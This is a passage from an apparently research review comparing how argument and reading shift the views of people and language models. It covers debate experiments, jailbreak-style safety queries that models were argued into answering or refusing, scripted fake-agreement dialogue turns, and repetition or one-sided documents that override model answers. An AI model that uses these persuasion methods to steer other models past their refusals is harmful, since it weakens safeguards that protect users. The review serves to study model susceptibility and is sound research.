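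If each claim adds 0.30 points, conversation would need about 10 to 12 more claims than the message to explain its advantage of 2.94 to 3.60 points. The average condition had only 5.6 claims per conversation, which would explain 1.7 points even if the message contained none. This check is rough, because GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 may have made more claims than average and the strategies differed in other ways, but it suggests that the number of claims may not explain the whole gap.

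The 2026 experiments come closer to a test because the researchers varied the amount of information while keeping the conversation. In one condition, they limited the model to roughly the message length and writing speed of elite human debaters.

| | Unconstrained model | Constrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Words per reply | 294 | 55 |
| Delay before each reply | Under 1 second | 92 seconds |
| Turns per conversation | 6.5 | 6.4 |
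| Fact-checkable claims per conversation | About 37 | About 12 |

The constraint reduced the model's effect by 4.2 points and erased its lead over debaters who had practised against it. The model made 25 fewer claims, so its effect fell by about 0.17 points per claim, a little over half the rate in the earlier paper. That fits diminishing returns. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 5 claims to 10 would increase persuasion about as much as going from 20 to 40. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, and inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones.

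Some of the loss may come from the 92-second wait, since the constraint changed speed as well as length. But people's ratings of the model suggest that information mattered more. Their ratings of its arguments and of how much they learned each fell by about 12 points, while ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood fell by 6 or 7.

The researchers suggest three reasons why more claims might persuade. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that suits a particular person, or people may take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. None of these requires the persuader to respond to anything. If they are the whole explanation, a document with 37 claims should persuade people who read it as well as a conversation with 37 would. The 2026 experiments did not include such a document.

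Some of the null results fit this explanation. Walter's readers saw all ten arguments, whereas the typical chatbot conversation used four and the typical human conversation used two. Polarization fell most among the readers and least after the human conversations, although these differences could be due to chance. The list contained arguments for both sides, so it is a poor guide to the effect of one-sided documents. In Argyle and colleagues' experiments, the motivational interview supplied no new information and was usually the least persuasive approach.

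Within Walter's chatbot conversations, however, each additional argument was associated with less moderation. Walter concludes that the extra arguments added little new and may have put people off. But the chatbot may also have kept arguing because a person was resisting, which would produce the same correlation.

Information may also change opinions more than actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type and found that their effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. In its second experiment, giving people information was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the worst way to get them to act, for example by signing a petition. If conversation persuades more than text because it gives people more information, that advantage could disappear when researchers measure behaviour.

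### Choosing which objections to answer

A live opponent can answer a person's actual objections, while a writer has to guess them in advance. Some researchers have tested part of this advantage by letting people choose which objections to read about.

*Scaling up interactive argumentation by providing counterarguments with a chatbot* (Altay, Schwartz and colleagues, 2022) presented the same case for genetically modified food in two ways. Some participants picked objections from a chatbot's menu and read the replies, while others saw all the objections and replies at once. Both groups became much more favourable to the food than people who read only that scientists agree it is safe. The researchers found no evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive than the full list. Chatbot users tended to pick the objections they took most seriously, so the menu gave them a meaningful choice. However,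 participants given the full list spent longer on it on average than chatbot users spent with the chatbot, which could have made up for any benefit of choosing.

Altay and other colleagues had better results with a chatbot about COVID-19 vaccines. The chatbot persuaded people more than a control text did, but the text was only 90 words long, and the chatbot also offered an explanation of why people should trust it.

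Brand and Stafford (2022), in *Using dialogues to increase positive attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines*, removed those differences. They recruited 716 people in the UK who had said they opposed the vaccines or were neutral about them. Everyone read the same statement about trust and then four written question-and-answer dialogues of 200 to 500 words each. Half the participants chose their dialogues, and the others received them at random. Across both groups, the share who did not intend to get vaccinated fell from 53% to 44%, and choosing made no detectable difference. Altay's vaccine chatbot had produced a similar fall, from 36% to 29%.

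The amount of information therefore explains the vaccine chatbot's success better than the choice of topics does. But all 20 of Brand and Stafford's dialogues addressed common worries about the vaccines, so even a randomly chosen one was probably relevant to most readers. Choosing topics might matter more with a long book that mostly covers other subjects. Participants also could not type their own objections or challenge an answer, so the experiment did not test live rebuttal.

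### Engagement

Conversation may persuade people because it holds their attention. In the 2025 experiments, participants stayed for seven turns on average, although they could leave after two and still receive their fixed payment.

In *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026) presented the same five arguments and supporting facts about recycling or public transport as an essay, a chatbot conversation or a text-based game in which players steered a story. Afterwards, 79% of chatbot users said the topic had become more important to them, compared with 29% of essay readers and 14% of game players. The game was also interactive, so interactivity alone does not explain the chatbot's higher figure.

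This is weak evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive. Only 43 people took part, and they estimated afterward how much their own attitudes had changed. Chatbot users were no more likely than essay readers to report a stronger intention to act. Self-reports were also unreliable about learning, since game players said they had learned less than essay readers did but scored higher on a quiz a day later. The groups received the same arguments and facts but may have spent different amounts of time on them, because the chatbot and game could take up to 25 minutes.

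Enjoyment seems to matter less than attention. Walter's participants enjoyed the chatbot most and thought it addressed their concerns best, yet it changed their opinions no more than the text did. Neither rating significantly predicted a change of opinion once the analysis controlled for how much people had learned, whether they had reinterpreted what they already knew, and whether they trusted the source.

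The evidence on whether more time helps is mixed. Brand and Stafford's participants were more likely to improve their view of the vaccines if they spent longer than the median of four minutes with the dialogues, but their intentions showed no such pattern. People who are open to changing their minds may also read for longer, so the extra time may not be the cause. In the cancer trial, the researchers assigned people to the longer format, and the three extra minutes brought no detectable gain.

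### When people move during a conversation

Ratings taken only before and after a conversation cannot show which part of it changed someone's mind. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) therefore asked people to rate their agreement after every message from the persuader, OpenAI's GPT-5. They sorted 84 of the resulting series of ratings by shape. In 44 of them, agreement barely changed. In the other 40, it changed a lot early on, then partly reversed and levelled off.

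The opening message of a conversation is much like a static text, because the persuader has had little to respond to. If people's views shift mostly at the start, later exchanges add less, which could help explain why a 200-word message achieved two thirds of the effect of a full conversation. An early shift followed by a partial retreat is also hard to reconcile with the idea that every claim adds the same amount. Diminishing returns fit the pattern better, but they would not explain the retreat.

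Moore and colleagues had no group that read a static text, so they could not measure what the later turns added. Asking for a rating after every message may also have changed the result by making people think harder about each message or stick to the rating they had just given.

A more direct test would compare three groups. The first would read only the persuader's opening message, the second would have a full conversation, and the third would read all the persuader's messages from someone else's conversation as a single text. If the third group moved as far as the second, the amount of material would be enough to explain why conversation persuades more than the opening message alone. If the third group moved less, taking part in the conversation must add something, either because the persuader answers a person's own objections or because replying keeps that person engaged.

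## Experiments that put models through both reading and argument

Geng and colleagues had four models both read and argue, and all four changed more of their answers after arguing than after reading. But the researchers asked different questions in the two experiments, and their detailed results suggest that the choice of questions and books explains part of the difference.

### Four activities

In each experiment, the researchers ask a model for its position, give it an activity, and ask again with the activity's material still in its context. Two of the activities involve argument. In a debate, two models start on opposite sides of a question and argue for ten rounds however they like. In what Geng and colleagues call persuasion, one model has up to ten rounds to change the other's answer using a single technique, such as citing facts, encouraging empathy or invoking respected leaders.

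The other two activities involve reading. For in-depth reading, the model receives the text of a book, paper or speech, cut off at 80,000 words, and summarizes the parts that capture the work's spirit. For research, an agent receives only the title, searches the web for material about the work, and summarizes what it finds.

The arguments concern 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries, and the researchers ran each one three times. Models wrote the dilemmas based on 39 principles in Michael Sandel's book *Justice*. The safety queries come from WildJailbreak, a set of requests for testing when models refuse to help. The researchers picked queries that one model would answer and the other would not. Their example asks for a guide to thanking public officials with gifts under an imaginary law that allows it. The request could be harmless fiction or a disguised attempt to get help with bribery.

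For reading and research, the researchers chose seven works they considered conservative, such as Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France*, and seven they considered progressive, such as the first volume of Karl Marx's *Capital*. They asked the models about 51 political topics, from gun control to compulsory voting.

### Shifts after debate and after reading

The table shows the percentage of stated positions and actions that changed in the four models that took part in both debate and reading.

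| Model | Stated position, debate | Stated position, reading | Action, debate | Action, reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 13.5 | 40.6 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 18.4 | 40.0 | 17.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 6.7 | 17.8 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 12.2 | 23.9 | 9.1 |

Debate shifted stated positions about four times as often as reading did in three of the models, but only 1.4 times as often in Claude. GPT-OSS-120B's actions shifted at nearly the same rate after reading and debate. Two other models, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, only read and did research. After reading, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated positions, more than any other model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 13.0%. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

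Telling the opponent to use a particular technique clearly strengthened the effect only on GPT-5. It changed between 60.8% and 72.7% of its stated positions, depending on the technique, and facts worked best. Claude changed between 15.1% and 29.3%, more than in open debate under some techniques and less under others. DeepSeek changed slightly fewer positions under every technique than in open debate.

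Some of the published averages don't match the results for individual works, so the numbers are less exact than their decimal places suggest. Averaging GPT-5's results for the 14 works gives a 10.4% shift in stated position, not the published 13.5%. The same calculation for Grok 4's actions gives 32.5%, not the 23.3% in the summary table. The averages for the other models' stated positions after reading do match wherever the paper lists each work separately.

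### How much of this could be chance

Geng and colleagues did not run a repeated-question control, in which a model answers twice with no activity in between. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models' confidence changes during conversations, includes one. The researchers asked each question in five new conversations and counted a change within one continuous conversation as drift only to the extent that it exceeded the variation between the new ones.

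Other results from Geng and colleagues can partly make up for the missing control. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its stated positions after research. If a model picks its usual side with probability p, its expected shift rate is at least 1 − p, even if the activity makes it certain of that side. GPT-5 must therefore have strayed from its usual answers at most about 1.7% of the time, so asking it twice with nothing in between would change at most about 3.4% of its answers. Its shift after reading is well above that on either calculation.

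In the argument experiments, random variation alone would give an expected shift rate of at most 50%, so GPT-5's 72.7% under factual persuasion is too high to be due to chance alone.

The results for GPT-OSS-120B are less convincing. It changed 22.8% to 24.4% of its stated positions in debate and under each of the five techniques. A model that picked its usual side 86% of the time would change about 24% of its answers if asked twice with no opponent. The results for Gemini's actions are doubtful for a similar reason, because 23% to 33% of them changed after each of the 14 works, whatever the work's politics.

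### Political direction

The differences between books are better evidence that reading has an effect. Claude changed its stated position on 22 topics (43.2%) after reading Roger Scruton's *Conservatism* but on only 3 (5.9%) after Jürgen Habermas's *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere*. That difference is far too large to be explained by randomness in Claude's first answers. Grok 4 changed 64.1% of its actions after *The Conservative Mind* and 10.3% after Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex*.

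Geng and colleagues report that every model moved towards the politics of the text. Geng adds on AIhub that statistical tests show the shifts were consistent in direction, not random, but the published tests cover only how often answers changed.

Conservative works produced larger shifts than progressive ones, which the researchers attribute to the models' starting positions. GPT-5 initially took the conservative side on 11 of the 51 topics, so a conservative work could move it to the conservative side on 40 topics, while a progressive work could move it to the progressive side on only 11. On average, it changed its answer on about 7.7 topics after reading a conservative work and 2.9 after a progressive one. If all those changes were towards the work's side, conservative works changed its answer on 19% of the topics where it had started on the opposing side, and progressive works on 26%.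 GPT-5's results are therefore not evidence that the conservative works were better argued.

### Longer conversations, longer texts and research

The researchers tested the effect of conversation length by giving an opponent between two and ten rounds to persuade GPT-5 or Claude with facts or empathy. The models' stated positions changed early and then levelled off, while their actions continued to change as the conversations grew longer. An experiment that stopped after two rounds could therefore miss much of the change in actions, even though it would capture much of the change in stated positions.

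For reading, the researchers compared extracts of 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens from two conservative and two progressive works. Longer conservative extracts generally produced larger shifts, up to the longest tested. With progressive works, models usually changed early or not at all, perhaps because they had few conservative positions left to give up. The researchers picked works that had already produced visible changes, so the pattern may not hold for other books. Longer extracts also contain more arguments and more repetition, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these from the effect of length itself.

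Research moved stated positions less than reading did in all six models. The rate fell from 27.2% with reading to 10.8% with research in Grok 4 and from 18.4% to 10.6% in Claude, but only from 12.2% to 10.1% in DeepSeek. Geng and colleagues noticed that research agents tended to collect short excerpts and write brief summaries instead of loading whole texts, partly because of copyright restrictions. Web pages about a book may also include reviews and criticism, so the material the agents read was probably less one-sided.

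Research had a weaker effect, but this does not mean that choosing its own sources protects a model. An experimenter could test for such protection by giving one agent's notes to a second agent that had not searched. If both agents' positions shifted equally, the searching itself would make no difference. Actions also changed about as often after research as after reading in Grok 4 and Gemini, although random variation may account for much of the change in Gemini.

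### Removing the most relevant sentences

A book might change a model's answer on rent control because a few passages discuss housing or property. To test this, Geng and colleagues ranked a book's sentences by their similarity to each political topic. They measured similarity with an embedding model, which represents text as lists of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. They then either replaced the closest 10, 50, 100 or 200 sentences with a redaction marker or showed the language model only those sentences.

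The researchers tested Grok 4 and DeepSeek with six works and ten topics. Grok 4 changed 90.0% of its stated positions after reading the three conservative works in full. The table shows the results when the researchers removed the closest sentences or showed the models only those sentences.

| Number of sentences | Shift with them removed (%) | Shift with only them shown (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86.7 | 76.7 |
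| 50 | 83.3 | 90.0 |
| 100 | 90.0 | 86.7 |
| 200 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

Removing the sentences about the topic made little difference to the shift, and the researchers conclude that it came mainly from the broader context of the book instead of specific information. They also say that the relevant sentences alone produced less change, but for Grok 4 and the conservative works, 50 sentences had the same effect as the full texts, and ten had most of it. The simplest explanation is that a few sentences convey much the same outlook as the rest of the book.

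The test cannot rule out an effect of the book's arguments. At about 25 words a sentence, an 80,000-word text has some 3,200 sentences, so removing 200 leaves about 94% of it. The remaining text might include a general case against government interference that never mentions housing but still applies to rent control. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their method mostly captures similarity of meaning and may miss other kinds of relevance.

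The reading prompt also includes the work's title. A model familiar with *The Conservative Mind* from training could infer the book's politics from the title alone, and the summary task makes the model restate the book's outlook. Grok 4 may also have been imitating how the author would answer. Testing models with only the title, and separately with a long book that has no political content, would help distinguish between these explanations.

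The test was also small, with 30 answers behind each Grok 4 percentage above, so one answer is worth 3.3 points. DeepSeek changed only 5 of 30 answers after reading the conservative works in full, which left little room to detect a reduction. Grok 4's 90% is far above its 34% average for conservative works in the main experiment, so answers on the ten topics were probably unusually easy to change.

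### Why the comparison does not rank the two routes

In the debates, the opponent addressed the exact question under test, whereas each book was tested on 51 topics, many of which it barely discussed. Suppose a book bears on one topic in five and reverses the model's position on half of those. Its overall shift rate would be 10%, even though it is as effective on the topics it covers as a debate with a 50% shift rate.

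The opponent also always argued against the model's initial stance, while half the works leaned the way most models already did. With only the seven conservative works counted, Claude's average stated shift rises to 27.5%, slightly above its 24.9% in debate. GPT-5's rises to 15.1%, still far below its 54.7% in debate. The ratings follow the same pattern. Debate moved Claude's ratings by 19.1 points against its initial stance, and *The Conservative Mind* moved them by 27.8. Debate moved GPT-5's ratings by 29.2 points, while the most effective work, the policy programme *Mandate for Leadership*, moved them by only 15.8. Argument may be more effective than reading for GPT-5, but for Claude the ranking depends on which books are chosen.

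The models also faced different opponents. The researchers selected separate dilemmas for the two closed models, GPT-5 and Claude, and for the two open ones. GPT-5's large shift may therefore be partly due to how well Claude argued. According to Geng and colleagues, Claude often refused the safety queries and was more likely to persuade the other model that they might be harmful. If GPT-5 first agreed to help with a disguised request for bribery advice and then refused, that was probably an improvement. The published totals combine such cases with changes of position on moral dilemmas, so we can't tell from them how often this happened.

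Even the measures of behaviour differ, since the model calls tools after reading but only describes a decision after a debate. In the street artists' case, the model can let the performance go ahead, scale it down or stop it, but the judging model has to match that decision to one of two statements. A slight change in a compromise could therefore count as a complete reversal.

Other researchers have found that debate can leave positions almost unchanged. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), models debated in groups of two or three and ended with their original choice 92.2% to 96.6% of the time across six settings. When the experimenters forced one participant to disagree, the share of replies that leaned towards disagreement rose from 25.7% in ordinary debates to 76.0%. The models that faced this disagreement changed their choice in only 7.7% of cases, up from 6.4%.

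In Geng and colleagues' experiments, five of the six models changed more than 7% of their stated positions just from reading. The debates in that study may have produced much larger shifts because the researchers chose questions on which the models disagreed and told the participants to persuade each other. The two studies also used different models. Still, the shift rate was 7% in one debate experiment and 55% in the other, so no single figure can describe the effect of argument.

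### The same arguments as a block or a dialogue

*Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) avoids several of these problems by using the same questions and arguments in two formats. The dataset has 30 contested historical, political and religious questions, such as whether the Great Schism between the Eastern and Western churches was a good religious event. Each question comes with three to seven arguments for one side, each a single plain sentence.

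In the block format, the model reads all the arguments in one paragraph and then the question. In the dialogue format, a user presents the arguments one at a time and asks the model to confirm each, with an inserted assistant message replying "YES" or "I agree" every time, and the question comes last. Five open models also answered each question with no arguments. A model counts as convinced if its answer was negative or neutral without the arguments and positive with them.

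The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model was convinced. Results are separate for questions that asked for "yes" or "no" and questions that asked for "I agree" or "I disagree", because the wording of the answer affected the results.

| Model | Yes/no, block | Yes/no, dialogue | Agree/disagree, block | Agree/disagree, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 46.7 | 6.7 | 36.7 | 53.3 |
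| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.7 | 36.7 | 43.3 | 40.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.7 | 26.7 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.0 | 3.3 | 53.3 | 16.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.0 | 16.7 | 10.0 | 40.0 |

Neither format is consistently stronger. For GPT-OSS-120B, the block worked far better on yes/no questions, and the dialogue worked better on agree/disagree questions. Cisneros-Velarde suggests that a yes/no answer is impersonal, which suits a plain list of arguments, while "I agree" is personal, which suits a record of past agreement. Mistral 7B does not fit this explanation, because the block convinced it far more often on the agree/disagree questions.

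The wording of the prompts may also help explain the yes/no result. In the published example, the yes/no block ends with a statement of the conclusion, that the Great Schism was a good religious event, just before the question about it. The dialogue and the agree/disagree block contain no such statement. If the yes/no blocks for other topics also included one, some of their advantage could come from the extra claim rather than the format.

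GPT-OSS-120B's 6.7% also makes the model look more resistant than it was. It answered "no" to 9 of the 30 questions without arguments, 5 after the block, and only 2 after the dialogue. But after the dialogue it gave no clear answer to 23 questions, so most of its lost opposition became neutrality instead of agreement. An experiment that counted abandoned positions would have ranked the dialogue higher.

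Chance is less of a problem here than in Geng and colleagues' experiments, because Cisneros-Velarde collected 50 responses to each question, took the majority answer and used a setting that minimizes random variation. But there are only 30 questions, so each one accounts for 3.3 percentage points, and GPT-OSS-120B's preference for the dialogue on agree/disagree questions is a difference of 16 questions to 11.

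The paper also tests a version that adds "Right?" or "Do you agree?" to a statement to ask the model to confirm it. On the agree/disagree form, the dialogue convinced four of the five models more often than the block did. On the yes/no form, all five models counted as neutral on every question before they saw any arguments, and neither format convinced any of them. Without arguments, three of the five never gave a neutral answer on the agree/disagree form, so the prompt wording or the scoring may explain the neutral results on the yes/no form.

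To check whether the content of the arguments mattered, Cisneros-Velarde replaced them with arguments about a different question. GPT-OSS-120B answered "yes" to 18 of the 30 yes/no questions when given a block of arguments about the question being asked. It answered "yes" to 6 when the arguments came from another question in the same class, close to its original 4. This replacement removed the whole case for the position, whereas Geng and colleagues' masking test left most of the book in place.

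The paper says that replacing the arguments consistently reduced their effect, but its tables contain exceptions. For Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B, replacement arguments from the same class gave exactly the same results as the originals on the direct agree/disagree questions. Either irrelevant arguments worked just as well on these small models, or the table repeats the original numbers by mistake.

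### Why the dialogue is not a live exchange

The experimenter wrote both the user's messages and the model's replies in the dialogue, so the model itself contributes only the final answer. In the scripted replies, the model accepts every argument, and the user never has to answer an objection. In a live exchange, the model might reject the second argument, and the user would have to defend it or try something else.

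By the definitions used here, both formats are therefore closer to reading than to arguing. The comparison at most tests whether a record of past agreement makes arguments more effective, and because the dialogue also splits the arguments across several messages, any difference could come from the splitting instead. Showing the same messages with neutral replies such as "I see" would help separate the two effects.

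Results also varied between models in another experiment. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that harmful advice strongly affected one model's answers to unrelated questions when it was presented as examples of an assistant's replies, but had little effect when the same advice was presented as documents. Several other models showed no such gap.

### The same evidence, observed or discussed

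A fairer comparison would give a model the same information in both conditions but let it write its own replies in only one. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. It uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and it reveals each story in stages. The model either only observes the evidence or takes part in a simulated conversation with the person telling the story, and then has to predict the forum's verdict.

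Models showed a persistent bias in favour of the user when they took part, compared with when they observed the same evidence. In a similar test with simulated patients, taking part made models worse at judging how urgently someone needed care. Both tasks have correct answers, unlike the political questions, so the researchers could tell that taking part made the models' judgements worse.

The user in these conversations describes events and doesn't try to refute the model's position, so the experiment shows an effect of conversation but not of argument. That effect may occur because the model's own sympathetic replies become part of the context. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports a result that fits this idea. A model's internal representations of what is factual changed much less after a story than after a conversation in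 which the model appeared to have played a role. But the stories were openly fictional, which alone might explain the difference.

Samanta and colleagues tested seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, all much smaller than today's leading systems. In another of their tasks, models estimated how biased a coin was from the results of its flips, given either all in one prompt or one message at a time. The difference between the two formats shrank as model size increased.

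## Experiments in which models only read

When models only read, researchers can control exactly what they see. Experiments have varied how often a claim appears, how many documents support it, whether opposing views are included, and whether the model reads the text in its context or during training.

### Repeated claims

*Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) reports what appears to be the first test of whether a language model shows the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to rate repeated statements as truer. The study compared 1,000 people with 1,000 participants simulated by a version of GPT-3. Each participant rated 32 statements, such as "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches", for truth, interest, importance or cheerfulness, then rated a second set of 32, half of them repeated from the first. GPT-3 retained nothing between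 prompts, so the second prompt listed the earlier statements and ratings.

GPT-3 rated a statement as more true if it had already rated that statement for something other than truth. For a statement in the middle of the six-point scale, the increase was 0.54 points, compared with 0.26 in people. Earlier exposure did not raise ratings of interest, importance or cheerfulness for either GPT-3 or people. This suggests an illusory truth effect rather than a general liking for familiar statements.

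Neither people nor GPT-3 showed the effect when the first rating was also for truth. In people, this fits other evidence that judging a claim's accuracy when first seeing it weakens the effect. A simpler explanation for GPT-3 is that it could copy its earlier truth rating from the prompt.

*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) tested four newer models with the same 100 statements. Each model played a social media user scrolling through five feeds of four posts, and could comment, reshare or do nothing. One claim appeared in all five feeds, and the other 15 posts appeared once each. The model then rated the repeated claim and three new ones on a seven-point scale. The researchers collected 336,000 ratings. The table shows how much higher or lower the models rated repeated claims than new ones.

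| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Cheerfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues interpret Gemma's results as illusory truth, because its truth ratings rose most, and Qwen's as mere exposure, because all its ratings rose and importance rose more than truth. Llama fits neither account, since its truth ratings rose slightly and its other ratings fell. Repetition had no detectable effect on GPT-5-nano's truth ratings, but the model rated repeated claims as less interesting.

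The difference between Gemma and Qwen is small. Gemma's ratings also rose for all four qualities, and Qwen's truth ratings rose slightly more than Gemma's. However the two are classified, both rated a claim about one point truer after seeing it in five feeds.

The experiment compares five exposures with none, so it can't show whether one exposure would have been enough. Some of the effect may also come from the models' own behaviour, because a model that commented approvingly on a claim or reshared it had its own endorsement in the context when it rated the claim.

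The rest of the feed also seems to have affected the ratings. Differences between simulated feeds accounted for about 25% of the variation in ratings, roughly as much as differences between the statements. Repetition, the quality being rated and the choice of model together explained only 6.4%. Identical runs produced nearly identical ratings, even at a setting that normally increases randomness, so chance is a minor concern.

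All four models are small, and larger ones may respond differently. Bouleimen and colleagues point out that GPT-5 changed more than half its stated positions in the debates run by Geng and colleagues, whereas repetition did not change GPT-5-nano's truth ratings. If GPT-5 is also unaffected by repetition, an opponent who only restated an objection for ten rounds would not shift its positions that much.

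### Documents against training, and against each other

The repeated posts gave no reasons for their claims. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, used longer passages from the web, which often gave some evidence or argument. The dataset has 1,635 contested yes/no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 passages, about half on each side. Naphade took the passage most similar to the question from each web page and left out website addresses and dates, so the experiment provides little evidence about how relevance or a source's reputation affects a model.

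Each model first answered without documents, which showed the answer it had learned in training. It then received up to ten documents that all opposed that answer. In one condition the documents came from different web pages, and in the other they were paraphrases of a single document. The table shows how many answers changed and how many documents each change took on average.

| Model | Changed by distinct documents (%) | Changed by paraphrases (%) | Distinct documents needed | Paraphrases needed |
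|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6 | 76.5 | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7 | 75.6 | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9 | 69.8 | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3 | 73.7 | 1.34 | 1.95 |

On most of these questions, documents overrode what the model had learned in training, and one or two were usually enough. Distinct documents changed answers sooner, but paraphrases eventually changed more of them. Because a paraphrase adds no new support, Naphade compares the result to the illusory truth effect and calls the models "heuristic followers" that respond to the amount of text instead of weighing the evidence.

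That description may be right, but other differences between the conditions could explain the result. The dataset averages fewer than five documents per side, although the test allowed up to ten, so the distinct documents may have run out before the paraphrases did. An automated rating also classed three quarters of the web passages as weak, and one published example of evidence that diamond mining does not help local economies is just a bibliography entry. A language model asked to paraphrase a passage probably turns it into cleaner prose.

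The experiment used 200 questions, so each gap of 6 to 12 points has a margin of error of about 9 points if the two conditions are treated as independent samples. The gap went in the same direction for all four models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But even a careful reader might have given the paraphrases some weight, because without source names, only their similarity suggested that the five passages came from one author and not from five people who agreed.

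Naphade also reports that larger models depart less from the answers they learned in training. Llama-3.1-70B's probability of answering "yes" supposedly moved by an average of only 0.0074 when it received all the documents on a question. The paper defines this measure as the average size of the shift regardless of direction, but the figure matches the difference between the model's average probability before the documents (0.681) and after them (0.688), in which shifts towards "yes" and "no" cancel out. A curve that Naphade fitted to ten models suggests a weaker effect of model size, with the average shift falling from 0.18 for a model with one billion parameters to about 0.12 for one with 70 billion.

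The models were poor at identifying which documents had influenced them. On 200 questions, Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document would change its decision most if removed, then removed each one in turn to check. The model was right 26% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing among the roughly nine documents per question. An agent's explanation of its conclusion is therefore weak evidence of which document swayed it.

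Asking the models to reason step by step shifted their answers by less than half a percentage point on average. Naphade takes this as a sign that the reasoning merely justified what the documents had already led the models to say. However, the prompt had the models answer before reasoning, so they may have been defending their answers. The experiment does not show whether reasoning about the documents first would have made the models harder to sway.

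### One side or both

When Naphade's models received documents from both sides, they changed only 10% to 22% of their answers. In another test, each model read one document for "yes" and one for "no" before receiving more on one side. Changing an answer then took more evidence, and fewer answers changed. Llama-3.1-70B also became less responsive to paraphrases relative to distinct documents, though paraphrases could still have the larger effect on some smaller models.

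In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) compared the effects of reading legal arguments from one side and from both. They chose 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the judges had disagreed, so neither verdict was clearly wrong. Four language models wrote submissions for each party, and 20 model configurations acted as judges.

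In the one-sided test, a judge model first decided a case from the facts alone. In a fresh prompt, it then read the facts and a submission by GPT-5.1, the most persuasive advocate, for the party it had ruled against. In the two-sided test, the judge read one submission for each party, written by two different models. These models were assigned to the parties at random, so each would win about half the time if the quality of advocacy made no difference.

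The table shows six of the judges. The third column gives the stronger advocate's win rate in the most uneven pairing, and the last shows how often a verdict changed when the researchers reversed the order of the parties and their submissions.

| Judge model | Changed verdict after one-sided submission (%) | Stronger advocate won (%) | Verdict changed with order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7 | 67 | 11 |
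| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11 | 73 | 18 |
| GPT-5.1 | 17 | 72 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 74 | 87 | 24 |
| Qwen3-32B | 93 | 82 | 26 |
| GPT-5-nano | 82 | 63 | 58 |

The Gemini, Claude, GPT-5.1 and Qwen rows show results at the higher of two reasoning settings, and the GPT-5-nano row shows results at minimal reasoning. For Gemini, the one-sided and order tests used version 3.1 because Google had withdrawn the earlier version.

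Qwen3-32B changed its verdict in 93% of the one-sided trials, so its decision depended almost entirely on which party had filed a submission. Chance cannot explain this, because the model gave its most common verdict 94% of the time when it saw only the facts. Gemini changed its verdict in 7% of the one-sided trials. This is no more than its ordinary inconsistency, since it gave its most common verdict 92% of the time when it saw only the facts, and the submissions may have had no effect on it.

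GPT-5-nano usually changed its verdict when it read a one-sided submission, and also when the order of the submissions was reversed. In the two-sided test, the better advocate had only a small advantage, which made the model seem hard to persuade. Suttle and Lillis conclude that such models appear independent because they cannot tell which argument is stronger. Giving a model both sides removes the one-sided pressure, but the verdict may be close to random if the model can't weigh the two cases.

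The legal trials give mixed evidence that the number of arguments itself persuades models. When one advocate made more arguments than the other, Qwen judges sided with that advocate in 55% to 59% of cases, while Gemini 3 Pro did so in 43% to 45%. Some advocates also tended to make more arguments than others, so these small preferences may partly reflect who wrote the submissions.

Researchers can test whether one-sided material misleads a model by using questions with known answers. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had models judge claims about COVID-19 after hearing from either two debaters or a single adviser. The adviser argued for a randomly assigned answer and was right half the time. The experiment varies whether the judge hears the other side, but judges in both formats could ask questions as well as read.

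Qwen2.5-7B judged 70.7% of claims correctly after a debate and about 52% after a consultation with one adviser. A judge who always believed the adviser would score 50%, so the model may have mostly followed whatever case it was given. People scored 70.1% after debates and 60.0% after consultations. Each debate contained six speeches by advocates, while each consultation contained three. To rule out the extra text as the cause of the improvement, the researchers would need to compare debates with longer one-sided cases.

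### How training on documents implants a claim

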